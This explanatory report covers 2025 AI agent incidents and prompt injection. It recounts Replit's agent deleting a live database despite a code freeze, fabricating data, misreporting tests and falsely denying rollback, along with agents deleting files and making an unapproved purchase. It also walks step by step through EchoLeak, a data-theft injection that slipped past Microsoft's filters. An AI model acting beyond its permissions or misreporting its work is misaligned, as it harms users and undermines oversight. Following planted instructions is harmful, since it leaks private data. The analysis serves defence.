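# Misuse and mishaps involving frontier labs' released agents in 2025

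## What the leading labs released in 2025 and how harm can arise

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. It takes an action, receives the result and chooses its next action. An agent can delete a file, press a "buy" button or send an email, whereas a chatbot only produces text, which changes nothing else until a person acts on it. During 2025 the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them), released several agents to paying subscribers and, in some cases, to anyone. Things went wrong in several unrelated ways. Agents wiped data their owners wanted to keep, researchers showed that a stranger could steer an agent by planting text in a web page, and criminals used agents to break into companies. Telling these apart requires knowing something about how an agent works and what each product could access.

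### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text or images and produces text. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and permissions. It first gives the model a list of tools and a format for requesting them. When the model's output contains a request in that format, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and passes everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces an answer with no request.

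A model can do serious work with only two tools. *Claude 4*, Anthropic's launch post for its May 2025 models, reports that Claude Opus 4 solved 72.5% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software faults. The model had one tool for running commands in a terminal (the text window where programmers type them) and another for editing files by replacing one string of characters with another.

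Suppose a programmer asks such an agent to find out why an online shop overcharges customers who have a discount.

1. The harness sends the model the request, some standing instructions and the list of two tools.
2. The model requests a run of the project's tests. The harness runs them and returns the output: for a price of 100 and a discount of 10%, the test expected 90 and got 99.90.
3. The model requests the contents of the pricing file. One line in it subtracts the discount rate, 0.10, straight from the price.
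4. The model requests an edit that multiplies the price by one minus the rate.
5. The model requests the tests again, they pass, and it writes a two-sentence summary and stops.

The programmer never mentioned the pricing file or the second run of the tests. She set a goal, and the model chose each step based on what the previous step had returned. This makes agents useful, but it also means that a misleading test result or a strange sentence in a file can lead an agent to do something nobody intended.

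*Introducing Codex* (2025) includes the standing instructions OpenAI gave its coding agent, Codex. They tell the model to wait for every command to finish, to save its changes in the version-control system Git, and to obey any file named AGENTS.md whose folder contains the code it is changing. Teams use these files to write down their conventions once. The rule also means that the agent follows instructions in files as well as those from the user, although OpenAI ranked the user's direct instructions higher.

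A harness can also use tools that other people wrote. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting a model to outside tools and data. A connector to a customer database, for example, works with every agent that supports MCP. Google (2025) advertised MCP support in its June developer newsletter as the way to extend its own terminal agent. Each connector adds to what an agent can damage by mistake.

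The usual safeguard is the permission prompt, a request for the user's approval before the agent carries out an action. In the example above, the harness might stop at step 4 and show the programmer the edit. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report released with Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, describes a test of the model without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind OpenAI expected from users. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. OpenAI estimated that asking for confirmation cut the risk by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. OpenAI was testing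 its own product on tasks it chose, and a prompt only helps if the user reads it before approving the action.

Approval prompts are also tedious, and the labs built ways around them. Anthropic's browser agent has an experimental "autonomous mode" that skips most confirmations, though the company's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* says it keeps some safeguards for highly sensitive actions. In November 2025 Anthropic added a milder option, listed as "Follow a plan" in its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025), which lets the user approve a plan once and the agent complete it without asking again. Terminal agents have comparable settings. With the prompts off, only the model's own training and any limits the harness enforces can stop a bad step.

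### The releases of 2025

The main products came out in this order.

- January 23, Operator. OpenAI opened it to Pro subscribers in the United States. It had a browser of its own on a remote machine, which the model read through screenshots and controlled by typing, clicking and scrolling. In OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the company explained that the agent would hand the browser to the user for logins and payment details and would decline banking transactions.
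- February 2, Deep Research. It could read the open web and any file that the user uploaded, run Python code on the material and write a report, usually within half an hour. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) left "real-world action" to Operator, so this was the product with the least power to break anything.
- February 24, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* presented it as a limited preview of a tool for the programmer's own terminal, able to search and edit files, run tests, send code to the hosting site GitHub and use other command-line programs. The exact day comes from a repost on a personal website, *claude 3.7 sonnet and claude code*. General release followed at the Claude 4 launch, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Live blog*, covered from the event on May 22.
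- April and May, Codex. OpenAI used the name for two things. Codex CLI, from April, runs in the user's terminal. The Codex of May 16 ran in the cloud, and OpenAI (2025), in a safety addendum of the same day, described a separate container for each agent (a sealed-off virtual computer) with the user's code inside and no internet access.
- June 25, Gemini CLI. Mullen and Salva (2025), in *Gemini CLI*, announced Google's free, open-source counterpart. Willison (2025), in *Gemini CLI*, pointed out that all three of the largest labs now had what he called a "terminal agent", a tool that reads and writes files and executes commands for the user. Google aimed it at more than code: the AI Agent Index's *Gemini CLI*, an entry in a catalogue at MIT, quotes the company on research and task management as well.
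- July 17, ChatGPT agent. It merged Operator with Deep Research and added a terminal. Through "connectors" it could also read from a user's other accounts: OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) mentions Gmail and GitHub, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) adds Google Drive.
- August 26, Claude for Chrome, later Claude in Chrome. This extension reads pages, clicks and fills in forms inside the user's own browser. Anthropic started with 1,000 subscribers and blocked whole categories of sites, financial services among them.
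- October 21, ChatGPT Atlas. OpenAI built a complete browser around ChatGPT, with an agent mode that could use the sites where the user had logged in. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not run code in the browser, download files or reach other programs and files on the computer. OpenAI has since deprecated Atlas.
- November, Antigravity. Google's code editor lets agents work in the editor, a terminal and a browser.

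What each product can damage depends mostly on the machine it runs on and the accounts it can use. Codex in its container could damage only a copy of the code, and the programmer could review the result before merging it into the real project. A terminal agent works on the programmer's own machine, where a careless command can delete anything the programmer could delete. The agent in Atlas could not access a folder on the disk, but it could access one in web storage if the user had logged in there.

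The labs loosened several of these limits within months. Eighteen days after releasing Codex, OpenAI let users give it internet access. Anthropic expanded Claude for Chrome from 1,000 users to every paid plan in under four months. In July, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT agent carried a higher overall risk than Operator, even with stronger safeguards, because it had more tools and more users.

### Lab-built agents and products on a lab's model

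Many people used the same models in 2025 through products that aren't on that list. Cursor, a code editor, and Replit, a service on which people build apps by describing them, come from separate companies that put their own harness around a lab's model. Anthropic named both as users of Claude when it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In May, Anthropic reported that GitHub planned to run the new coding agent in its Copilot product on Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic also released a kit for building agents on the same core as Claude Code, so outside developers who use it get part of their harness from the lab as well.

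The distinction matters for blame because two companies are usually behind a harmful action. If an agent deletes a user's data, a lab trained the model that requested the deletion, and the product's maker wrote the harness that executed it. The product's maker therefore decided whether the agent could reach live data, whether it needed approval first and whether a backup existed. When Replit's agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, Replit had decided what the agent could reach, whichever lab's model chose the command. A user who says "Claude deleted my files" may therefore be right about the model but blame the wrong company. With Claude Code or Codex, the lab fills both roles, so no one else is responsible, except perhaps a user who switched off the approval prompts. A product company can block a specific command the same afternoon, while a lab needs months to train a more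 careful model, though that model then helps every product that adopts it.

### One deleted folder, three explanations

In a hypothetical case, a small firm keeps its unpaid invoices in one folder, which an agent can access. One morning the folder is gone. The agent's log contains the command that deleted it and nothing else of interest.

An agent could delete a bookkeeper's folder of invoices for different reasons. She might ask it to free up disk space, and it might mistake the folder for a duplicate of an older one. She might ask it to summarise a contract that arrived by email and contains white text on a white background telling any AI system to delete the invoices. Or she might have just learned that she is losing her job, and tell the agent to delete the folder so that the firm can't collect the money it is owed.

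The command and the loss are the same each time, so the classification depends on whose purpose the deletion served. If it served nobody's, because the agent was trying to help the bookkeeper and made a mistake, the case is a mishap, meaning harm done by an agent while it works for its legitimate user, with no attacker involved. If it served the purpose of whoever wrote the white text, the case is a prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if they came from its user. If it served the bookkeeper's purpose, the case is misuse, meaning harm done with an agent because the person directing it intends the harm. Misuse also covers an outsider who opens an account and uses the agent to attack other people's computers, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

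OpenAI made almost the same distinctions for Operator in January, but worded them oddly. Its system card describes a "misaligned" user who asks for something harmful, a misaligned model that makes a harmful mistake and a misaligned website that sets a trap. Dentosal, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, found the word reasonable for users and websites but questioned it for a model that merely makes a mistake. The objection seems right, because "misaligned" suggests a system with its own aims, and a wrong food order is no evidence of that. An agent that deleted the invoices for its own ends would be a fourth answer to the question of purpose, but establishing this would take much more evidence than a missing folder. At one point the card also classes prompt injection as a model mistake. This is partly fair, since the model does err when it obeys the white text, but it omits the attacker.

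Permission prompts can stop mishaps and attacks by outsiders, but not misuse by the user. A bookkeeper who sees a request to delete the invoices will refuse it if the agent has blundered or a stranger has tricked it, but she will approve it if she wants them gone. For misuse, a lab has to rely on the model refusing or on catching the account afterwards. Operator refused 97% of the harmful tasks in OpenAI's internal test. When OpenAI moved it to the newer o3 model, refusals of illicit activities rose from 97% to 100%, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 30% to 13%. But tests of this kind use requests that look harmful, such as an order for drug ingredients. Misuse can also involve requests that honest users make all the time, such as deleting a folder.

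Classifying a real case therefore requires knowing what was said in the conversation, what the agent read and who was typing, as well as what damage resulted. Outsiders seldom have all of this information.

Some of the best-documented cases are demonstrations, which are attacks that researchers carry out to prove a weakness, with no known victim. Before it released Claude for Chrome, Anthropic tested the agent with an email that posed as a message from the user's employer. The email asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary. The agent went through the inbox and deleted the emails. Anthropic then added defences that stopped this particular attack. Such a test proves that the weakness existed in one version of a product under one set of conditions, but it doesn't show whether any criminal ever tried the same thing. When there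 is a real victim, harm certainly occurred, but the account often comes from the victim or from the company whose product did the damage, and both have a stake in how the story is told.

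## Agents that deleted data or spent money without permission

The best-known mishap of 2025 happened on Replit, an app-building service that runs a lab's model inside its own harness. Jason Lemkin, the customer, is an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He spent about twelve days trying "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and leaving the code to a model, and he posted on X as he went. Most of what the public knows about the case comes from those posts and the replies of Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad.

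### The Replit deletion

Gil reports in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that Lemkin began posting on July 11 and gave himself 30 days to build a working app. He enjoyed it at first, and by July 17 he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, in posts that appear in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). He didn't mind that he had run up $607.70 in charges in three and a half days, on top of a $25 monthly plan.

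According to Gil's chronology, the agent was fabricating data by the fourth day. It had produced false reports, invented people, overwritten real database entries with fake ones, and built a dummy algorithm that made the app appear to work. Lemkin also complained that the agent misreported a unit test, an automatic check on one small part of a program. In a later video, he described a database of 4,000 fictional people.

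Retellings often treat the fake data as part of the deletion. According to flyingpenguin's *AI Coding Tools Are Destroying Data and Drives Without Warning*, the agent deleted the database and then produced fake data to hide its mistakes. But the fake entries date from the fourth day and the deletion from the eighth or ninth, so the entries can't have been a cover for it. Accounts also differ on which incident Lemkin's most famous complaint was about. The Register places his remark about telling the agent something "eleven times in ALL CAPS" right after the fictional people, whereas in SaaStr's own account, eleven capitalised warnings were about the code freeze.

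Lemkin had declared a code freeze in writing, meaning that nobody was to change the software. The project's standing instructions, in a file called replit.md, prohibited further changes without explicit permission and required the agent to show every proposed change before making it. On July 18 he posted that the agent had deleted his entire database during the freeze. The database had held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

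According to the agent's output, in screenshots that heise online's *Artificial intelligence* describes, the database appeared empty and the agent then ran `npm run db:push` without permission. That command runs whatever script the project has named db:push. By convention, such a script changes a database's tables to match their description in the code, and it can delete tables that no longer fit, along with their data.

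If the database already looked empty before the command ran, the command may not have emptied it. In his first post on the subject, Lemkin wondered whether Replit had deleted the data between two of his sessions. Perhaps the database only looked empty because a query failed or went to the wrong place, and the command then destroyed the records. Or something had removed them earlier, and the command was a clumsy repair. Outsiders can't tell which happened because, as The Stack pointed out, Lemkin never posted his exact prompts or the whole sequence. Replit's Masad did acknowledge, in a post that SFist (2025) reproduced, that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which serves real users, and that this should never be possible.

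When Lemkin then asked about getting the data back, the agent replied that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, did not cover databases. Both statements were false. On July 19 Lemkin reported that he had tried the rollback and it had worked. Replit's beginners' documentation, which The Stack quoted, lists database changes among the things a rollback reverses. In TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Masad explained the error by saying that the agent had no access to the right internal documents. A model without them can still produce a confident answer, and "database rollback is impossible" would be correct for many other services.

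This second error could have done more damage than the first. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statement about the database instead of relying on it. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* reported, also without checking, that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost.

The lasting damage was smaller than the headlines suggested. According to heise online, Lemkin said the app was a demonstration, although its data was real, and put his loss at around 100 hours of work. The Stack called it a pet project. Still, he had good reason to expect the agent to stop when told to. On July 20 he declared another code freeze and posted that there was no way to enforce one on services like Replit. Seconds later, he saw the agent change code again.

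Masad offered a refund and promised a postmortem. He also announced several changes:

- Replit would give each app separate databases for development and production. Until then a single database had served for previews, tests and live use, which Lemkin hadn't realised.
- A planning mode would let users discuss a project with the agent while it could change nothing.
- Restoring an earlier state would take one click, and the agent would have access to Replit's documentation, so that it could point users to the function.

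SaaStr judged that the first change would have prevented the deletion. It was less impressed with the planning mode, which it didn't think enforced a real freeze. That seems right, because the protection lasts only while the user stays in that mode, and a freeze is supposed to hold while other work continues.

### Which model it was

Replit (2025) announced in its May 23 changelog that its agent now ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. heise online concluded from Lemkin's screenshots that he had apparently switched from the larger Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4 for cost and performance reasons. The Stack reported that he used both models. The Twenty Minute VC (2025), an investors' podcast, discussed the incident on July 24 and followed it with a segment on why Claude "lies".

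The model was almost certainly one of Anthropic's and most likely Sonnet 4, but the evidence doesn't establish which of the two produced the command that deleted the data. In his replies, Masad blamed Replit's set-up and named no model. With a separate test database, the same command would have deleted only test data.

### Instructions and enforced limits

When Lemkin told Replit's agent to make no more changes, the harness added his instruction to the text that the model reads before each step. This made the model less likely to request a change, but no part of the system checked its requests against the instruction. The database server checked only what the agent's account had permission to do, and that account could alter live data.

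An enforced limit is applied by a part of the system that the model's output can't change. Suppose the harness connects the agent to a database through an account that can only read the tables. The model may still produce a command to delete every customer record, but the server checks the account's permissions, refuses the command and returns an error. It does this whether the model misread the instruction or lost track of it over 100 hours of later conversation.

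The gap in reliability between telling an agent to observe a freeze and giving it a read-only account widens as the job gets longer. Suppose an agent respects the freeze on 999 of every 1,000 steps and, for simplicity, that the steps are independent. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. An agent that follows the freeze for an afternoon will therefore probably violate it at some point during a long project. Repeating the instruction eleven times in capitals might raise the compliance rate per step slightly, but with a read-only account, the chance of a deletion through that account is zero at every step.

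Limits can be set in the wrong place, and they can block useful work. A lock on the code files would not have stopped `npm run db:push`, because that command changes a database and leaves the code as it is. An agent that can't see the live data can't investigate a fault that occurs only there. According to Replit's documentation, development databases have run on the company's own infrastructure since December 4, 2025, while production databases run on a different service, Neon. But in February 2026, within seven months of the accident, Replit (2026) announced that the agent could now view and query production data. This loosened the separation slightly, though viewing data is much less dangerous than changing it.

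Professional programmers were mostly unsurprised. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that developers should never rely on AI guardrails alone and should use the controls they already have for people. A company wouldn't normally let a new employee experiment on the live customer database with only a written warning. Lemkin came to a similar view, and a few days after the deletion he advised users to know exactly what data an agent can touch and assume it will touch it. His team went on building with Replit, and SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production* explains how. For a tool that estimates company valuations, Lemkin first worked through more than 4,000 deals and tested the calculations outside Replit, then had Replit's agent build only the interface around the results.

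### The agent's confession

The story spread so widely partly because the agent seemed to confess. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reproduces much of the exchange. Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a code and action freeze. The agent replied that it had, listed its offences and called the event a catastrophic failure. When Lemkin asked for a score, it rated the severity of its conduct at 95 out of 100. Pressed for a reason, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking".

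The model's statement that it panicked is very little evidence of why it ran the command. When it wrote that reply, it had the conversation to work from, including the freeze, the command, the missing data and the angry customer's accusation, but no record of the computation that led to the command. It produced text that fit the conversation. Its training data is full of apologies from people who broke something at work, and they often write that they panicked, so the model was likely to use the word whatever had caused the command.

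Some models write out their reasoning before they act. Though imperfect, a log of that reasoning would be better evidence than a later explanation because it would predate both the damage and the accusation.

In a Hacker News discussion about a different deletion, a copy of which is on the site frontpage, users argued about whether it is useful to ask an agent why it did something. chowells saw no point, because the answer only imitates what a human might offer and has no predictive value. gpm thought the question could be useful, because the model can read a long session log faster than its user can and may notice that a command failed or that part of its output was missing. nullc suggested a test in which the user writes a fake log and asks the model why it did the things described there, to see it give reasons for things it never did.

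If nullc's test works as described, it shows that the agent's explanation comes from reading the log, not from any memory of the act. That is compatible with gpm's point, since a person who wasn't there can also read a log and find the fault. A confession is therefore best treated as a lead to check. Replit's agent made a confident but false statement about rollback, which gave little reason to trust it further than that.

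"Lying" has the same problem. SaaStr wrote that the agent tried to conceal the deletion, and Lemkin used similar words for the false test reports. Some of that output may well have hidden faults from him. But a wrong answer about backups, from a model that lacked the documentation on backups, doesn't require a wish to deceive anyone. (Whether any of these acts point to goals of the agent's own is a larger question, and a few screenshots can't answer it.)

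### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware who said he was not a developer, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, on a Windows machine. He wanted to move the files from his experiments with Claude Code into a new folder, but the agent lost nearly all of them. The incident was discussed on Hacker News.

Here the commands matter more than the apology. With invented names and only three files, the sequence that Gupta reconstructed goes like this:

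1. `mkdir ..\archive` is meant to create a folder called "archive", one level up. The command fails, but the agent carries on as if the folder existed.
2. `move notes.txt ..\archive` is meant to put the first file into that folder. There is no such folder, so Windows treats "archive" as a new name for the file. The notes leave the project folder and become a file called "archive".
3. `move budget.txt ..\archive` does the same to the second file. A file called "archive" already exists, and Windows replaces it. The notes are gone.
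4. `move plan.txt ..\archive` replaces the budget.

The project folder is now empty. The only remaining file is called "archive", and it contains the plan. With 50 files, 49 would be lost instead of two. Only the first step failed. Windows handled each later command normally, so an agent that checked only for error messages would have seen three successful moves.

Gupta's explanation works only if the agent's `move` commands could replace existing files without confirmation, which is plausible for an automated tool. Windows normally requires confirmation when a person types the command at a prompt, but not when it runs from a script.

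One extra command after step 1, to list the new folder, would have exposed the error. A permission prompt would probably not have helped. Gupta had asked for his files to be moved into a new folder, and every command would have looked to him like part of that request, so he would have missed the error too.

The source of the belief is less certain. The model may have ignored an error message, or the harness (the software around the model) may never have passed one on. In the discussion, gpm reported seeing coding tools in which the model couldn't tell whether a terminal command had failed. If that happened here, the fault would lie partly in the harness. Google supplied both the model and the harness for Gemini CLI.

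Gemini CLI also produced a confession, which referred to "gross incompetence" and a complete and catastrophic failure. More usefully, it suggested that the command to create the folder had probably failed silently, which agrees with Gupta's own analysis. It also stated, wrongly or at least unhelpfully, that the files had gone to "an unknown location" and that security restrictions prevented any search outside the project folder. If the restrictions were real, the agent could move files out of the folder with a terminal command but couldn't search for them afterwards.

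Gupta's session log is good evidence of how Gemini CLI reportedly deleted his files, but little confirms the loss. He published the log with his complaint on Google's own GitHub page. AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, an entry in a public catalogue of harm involving AI, links to the log but calls it "purported" and lists a single press report. A reporter for Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025) contacted Gupta, who confirmed that the account was his, but the log remains the only evidence for the loss. Google didn't answer Mashable's questions, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. In the Replit case, by contrast, the company admitted the deletion, but the full sequence of events never came out.

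### Claude Code and Antigravity

Gupta wrote that he was now ready to pay for Claude, which he expected not to delete his files by accident. Several people in the discussion warned him that it might. One said he or she had asked Claude Sonnet 4 to remove a single function from a file, and it had deleted the file. Another said the same had happened with a request to remove a single test. A third, dkersten, had given Claude a to-do list on which one item, the database code, was already ticked off. Claude did the item again, starting by deleting the existing files in that code's directory. When asked why, it replied that it had thought the task was still to do.

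These are forum anecdotes with no logs attached. They are also mild, since nobody in the group lost anything important. Programmers keep their work in version control, which stores earlier versions of every file, and dkersten saved to it before each request to the agent.

In December 2025, a Reddit user reported that Claude Code had deleted his Mac's home directory, which normally holds a user's documents, settings and saved passwords. The command he posted was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. `rm -rf` deletes everything in the folders listed after it, without asking for confirmation or using a recycle bin. The first three names are project folders, but `~/` is shorthand for the home directory, so adding it to a routine clean-up command would be enough to cause the deletion.

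Claude Code normally asks before it runs a command like this, so either the user approved it or he had loosened the settings, which some coders do partly to save time, according to Fortune (2026). Being asked might not have protected him, because someone who has approved 40 clean-up commands in a day won't always read the next one to the end. The command would certainly have had the effect he described, but the case rests on his own post and Anthropic has not publicly confirmed it, so it should count as a credible report rather than an established fact.

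Google's code editor Antigravity drew a similar complaint within weeks of its release in November. A user reported that he had wanted to clear a project's cache, the temporary files that a program can rebuild, and that the agent had instead deleted everything on his D: drive. He had turned on the mode that lets Antigravity run terminal commands without approval. The deletion command targeted the top level of the drive instead of a folder inside it. Google told journalists that it was aware of the report and was investigating, but did not confirm the user's account of the cause.

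According to flyingpenguin, several people on Reddit also said that Antigravity had wiped parts of their projects without permission. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a later post on Google's developer forum, a user dated the loss of an entire C: drive to July 21, 2026. The agent again had direct access to the terminal. Neither source includes independent confirmation. Several similar reports make the general fault more believable, but people who have read earlier reports may be quicker to see the same fault in their own case, and a user who has lost data may blame the newest program on the drive.

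### Operator buys eggs

In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tried Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI had released about two weeks earlier. He asked it to find cheap eggs that he could have delivered. Without his approval, it bought a dozen through the grocery service Instacart for about $31, including delivery charges and the tip.

Neither of Operator's safeguards stopped the purchase. The first hands the browser to the user to enter payment details, which does little if the shopping account already has a card on file. The second, asking the user for confirmation, depended on the model recognising that it was about to make a purchase. In OpenAI's own test, the model asked 92% of the time, so it failed to ask in about one case in 12.

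The confirmation was therefore closer to Lemkin's freeze than to a locked database, because it relied on the model to stop and ask, as it had learned to do and usually did. A bank's requirement that customers approve every card payment on their phones is more like the locked database, because nothing the agent outputs can supply the approval.

OpenAI acknowledged to Fowler that the agent had failed to ask and said it was working on the problem. This case is among the best supported here, with a named journalist, a specific charge and an admission from the developer, though it also involved by far the smallest loss.

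### Comparing the causes

The five cases look alike in a headline, but the failures behind them differ.

| Case | Ignored instruction | False belief about the machine | More access than the task needed | Missing confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, the written freeze | Possibly, the "empty" database | Yes, live data during development | Yes, despite an order to show changes first |
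| Gemini CLI | No | Yes, a folder that didn't exist | Somewhat, it could move files out of the project | Would hardly have helped |
| Claude Code | None reported | Unclear | Yes, the whole home directory | Prompt switched off or approved unread |
| Antigravity | Went beyond a request to clear a cache | Unclear, the command had the wrong target | Yes, the whole drive | Switched off by the user |
| Operator | Went beyond a request to search | No | Yes, an account that could pay | Yes |

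A more obedient model would have helped Lemkin and Fowler, but not Gupta, whose agent was faithfully carrying out his request on a machine that wasn't in the state the agent assumed. His case needed a check after each step, preferably one that the harness always runs, whether or not the model requests it. Asking the user to confirm an action helps when the user can see from the question that something is wrong. The problem is easy to see in "Buy these eggs for $31?", but in a command ending in `~/`, only a user who knows the notation and is still paying attention would see it.

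Excessive access appears in every row, though only weakly for Gemini CLI. This is partly because mishaps that permissions prevent are rarely reported. If an agent requests a disastrous deletion but lacks permission to carry it out, the only result is an error message. The table therefore can't establish that excessive access causes agents to make mistakes. It does show that developers can make a mistake harmless by restricting access, without knowing in advance what form the mistake will take.

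Backups made the biggest difference to the outcome in these cases. Lemkin's agent deleted his records, but he had them back by the next day because Replit kept copies that the command hadn't touched. Gupta had no copy to restore. Version control alone isn't enough, because its history usually sits in a hidden folder inside the project, and a commenter in the Hacker News discussion warned that an agent can delete that folder as easily as any other. He advised running the agent under a separate user account that can change only the files it is supposed to edit. Others in the discussion kept a second copy of their work on another machine.

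## Prompt injection and the leaking of private data

Unlike the mishaps above, a prompt injection involves an attacker, who only has to plant text where the agent will read it and needs no password or access to the victim's computer. In 2025 security researchers used this method to get private data out of products from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These were demonstrations, and none of the five cases below has a known victim.

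### One stream of text

Each time the harness calls the model, it sends one text containing the product maker's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched so far, such as emails or search results. The model processes this text as a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and computes a likely continuation.

In the earlier example, the contract contained white text telling any AI system to delete the invoices. The bookkeeper's request for a summary and the stranger's order to delete reach the model as sentences in the same text. The model receives only the words, not the white colour that hid the order from the bookkeeper. Neither sentence carries a reliable mark of who wrote it, so the model has to guess who wrote each one from its wording and position.

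A harness can reduce the risk by marking where the contract begins and ends and telling the model to treat everything in between only as data. These labels are also text, so an attacker can forge them. In two of the demonstrations below, the hidden instructions began with fake markers for the end of the document or the calendar. A careful harness can strip out such forgeries, but even genuine labels only make the model less likely to follow instructions in the contract, just as Lemkin's written freeze only made Replit's agent less likely to change code.

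Labs also train models to give the user's words priority over anything in a document. In December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reviewed labels, training and detection of suspicious text. It described all three as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. The NCSC, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, wrote that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'".

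A model can't ignore every instruction it finds in a file, because users often want it to follow them. Codex is supposed to obey the AGENTS.md files in a project. Someone who forwards a letter from the tax office and asks the agent to "deal with this" wants it to do what the letter asks. Whether a sentence counts as an order therefore depends on what the user would have wanted rather than on its grammar.

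Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A vulnerable website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, such as a surname. A visitor who types a fragment of a command instead can make the database run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the website sends the database a command with a gap in it, then sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database never treats that text as a command.

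No one has found an equivalent for language models, because they process the command and the contents in the same computation. The NCSC's author thought that prompt injection might never be completely cured. He preferred to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that has authority and can be tricked into using it for someone who has none. The Record reported his conclusion that no product can entirely remove the risk. The practical response is to limit what the model can do, which was also the lesson of the Replit incident.

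People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the user persuades a model to produce something its maker forbids, such as a recipe for napalm. Willison (2025) worried in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse the two dismiss both as an embarrassment for the lab. But a prompt injection can expose the user's private data, whereas a jailbreak gives the user what he wanted.

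### Three conditions for theft

Willison argued that an attacker can steal data through an agent when it combines three things:

- access to private data,
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written,
- a way to send data out.

Suppose an estate agency has an assistant that reads the office inbox, searches client files and opens web pages. A stranger emails it instructions to find the clients' bank details, add them to the address of a page on his own site, and open that page.

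Removing any one of the three conditions blocks the theft, even when the model is completely fooled. If the assistant can see only public property listings, it may follow the stranger's instructions but will find no bank details. If it can read only documents written by the agency's own staff, the stranger's email never reaches the model, though a dishonest employee could still plant something. If it can only write plain text on the user's screen, the bank details may appear there, but the stranger won't receive them.

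The last condition is much harder to remove than it looks, because even an agent that can only read the web sends information when it requests a page. An address can carry extra text after the name of the site, and the site's server normally records every address it receives. If an assistant puts an account number in the address, whoever runs the server receives it, even if the page is blank. Images are requested in the same way, and chat programs usually load them without a click.

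These conditions apply to data theft, but not to every harm from an injection. When Anthropic's browser agent deleted emails in the company's own test, the attacker needed only a way to get instructions to the agent and an agent with permission to delete, not a way to send data out of the inbox.

In June 2025 Willison listed 14 earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Operator in February 2025, and three more from the preceding weeks. Vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. This works for a product that one company controls, but not when users combine connectors themselves. Willison's example was GitHub's official MCP connector, which combined all three conditions. An agent using it could read public bug reports that anyone can write, open the user's private code, and publish that code in a proposed change.

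### EchoLeak, step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and the other Office programs, built on OpenAI's models. In January 2025 Aim Security, a start-up, found that an outsider could extract data from Copilot by sending one email. Aim called the attack EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the steps of the attack, and *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) adds some details from Aim's write-up.

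1. The attacker emails an employee. The message reads like office correspondence addressed to a person and never mentions Copilot or AI. Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections, but the classifier missed this one.
2. The email sits in the inbox, perhaps unread. It covers subjects that staff are likely to ask about, such as the onboarding of new employees or leave of absence.
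3. The employee asks Copilot about one of these subjects. Before the model answers, a search picks out relevant passages from the employee's emails and files and adds them to the model's input. (The technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.) The attacker's email matches the question, so it arrives next to genuine company documents.
4. The model follows the email's instructions. It takes the most sensitive item in its input and writes it into a web address in its answer. It also leaves the email out of its sources, because the email asked for that. Microsoft's software removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the usual way of writing them and missed a rarer one.
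5. The address is that of an image, so the employee's program tries to load it at once. Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites. One of those was a service belonging to Teams, which would fetch any address passed to it. The request goes to Teams, Teams passes it on, and the secret arrives at the attacker's server.

Microsoft had anticipated this kind of attack and put a check at nearly every stage. Each check tested for a particular form, such as a suspicious phrase, a link written in a familiar format or an unknown site. None tested whether an outsider's email should influence an answer drawn from internal documents. Reddy and Gujral suggest keeping outside material out of such answers unless the user asks for it. That would have removed the attacker's way in, but it would also make Copilot worse at answering questions about customers and suppliers.

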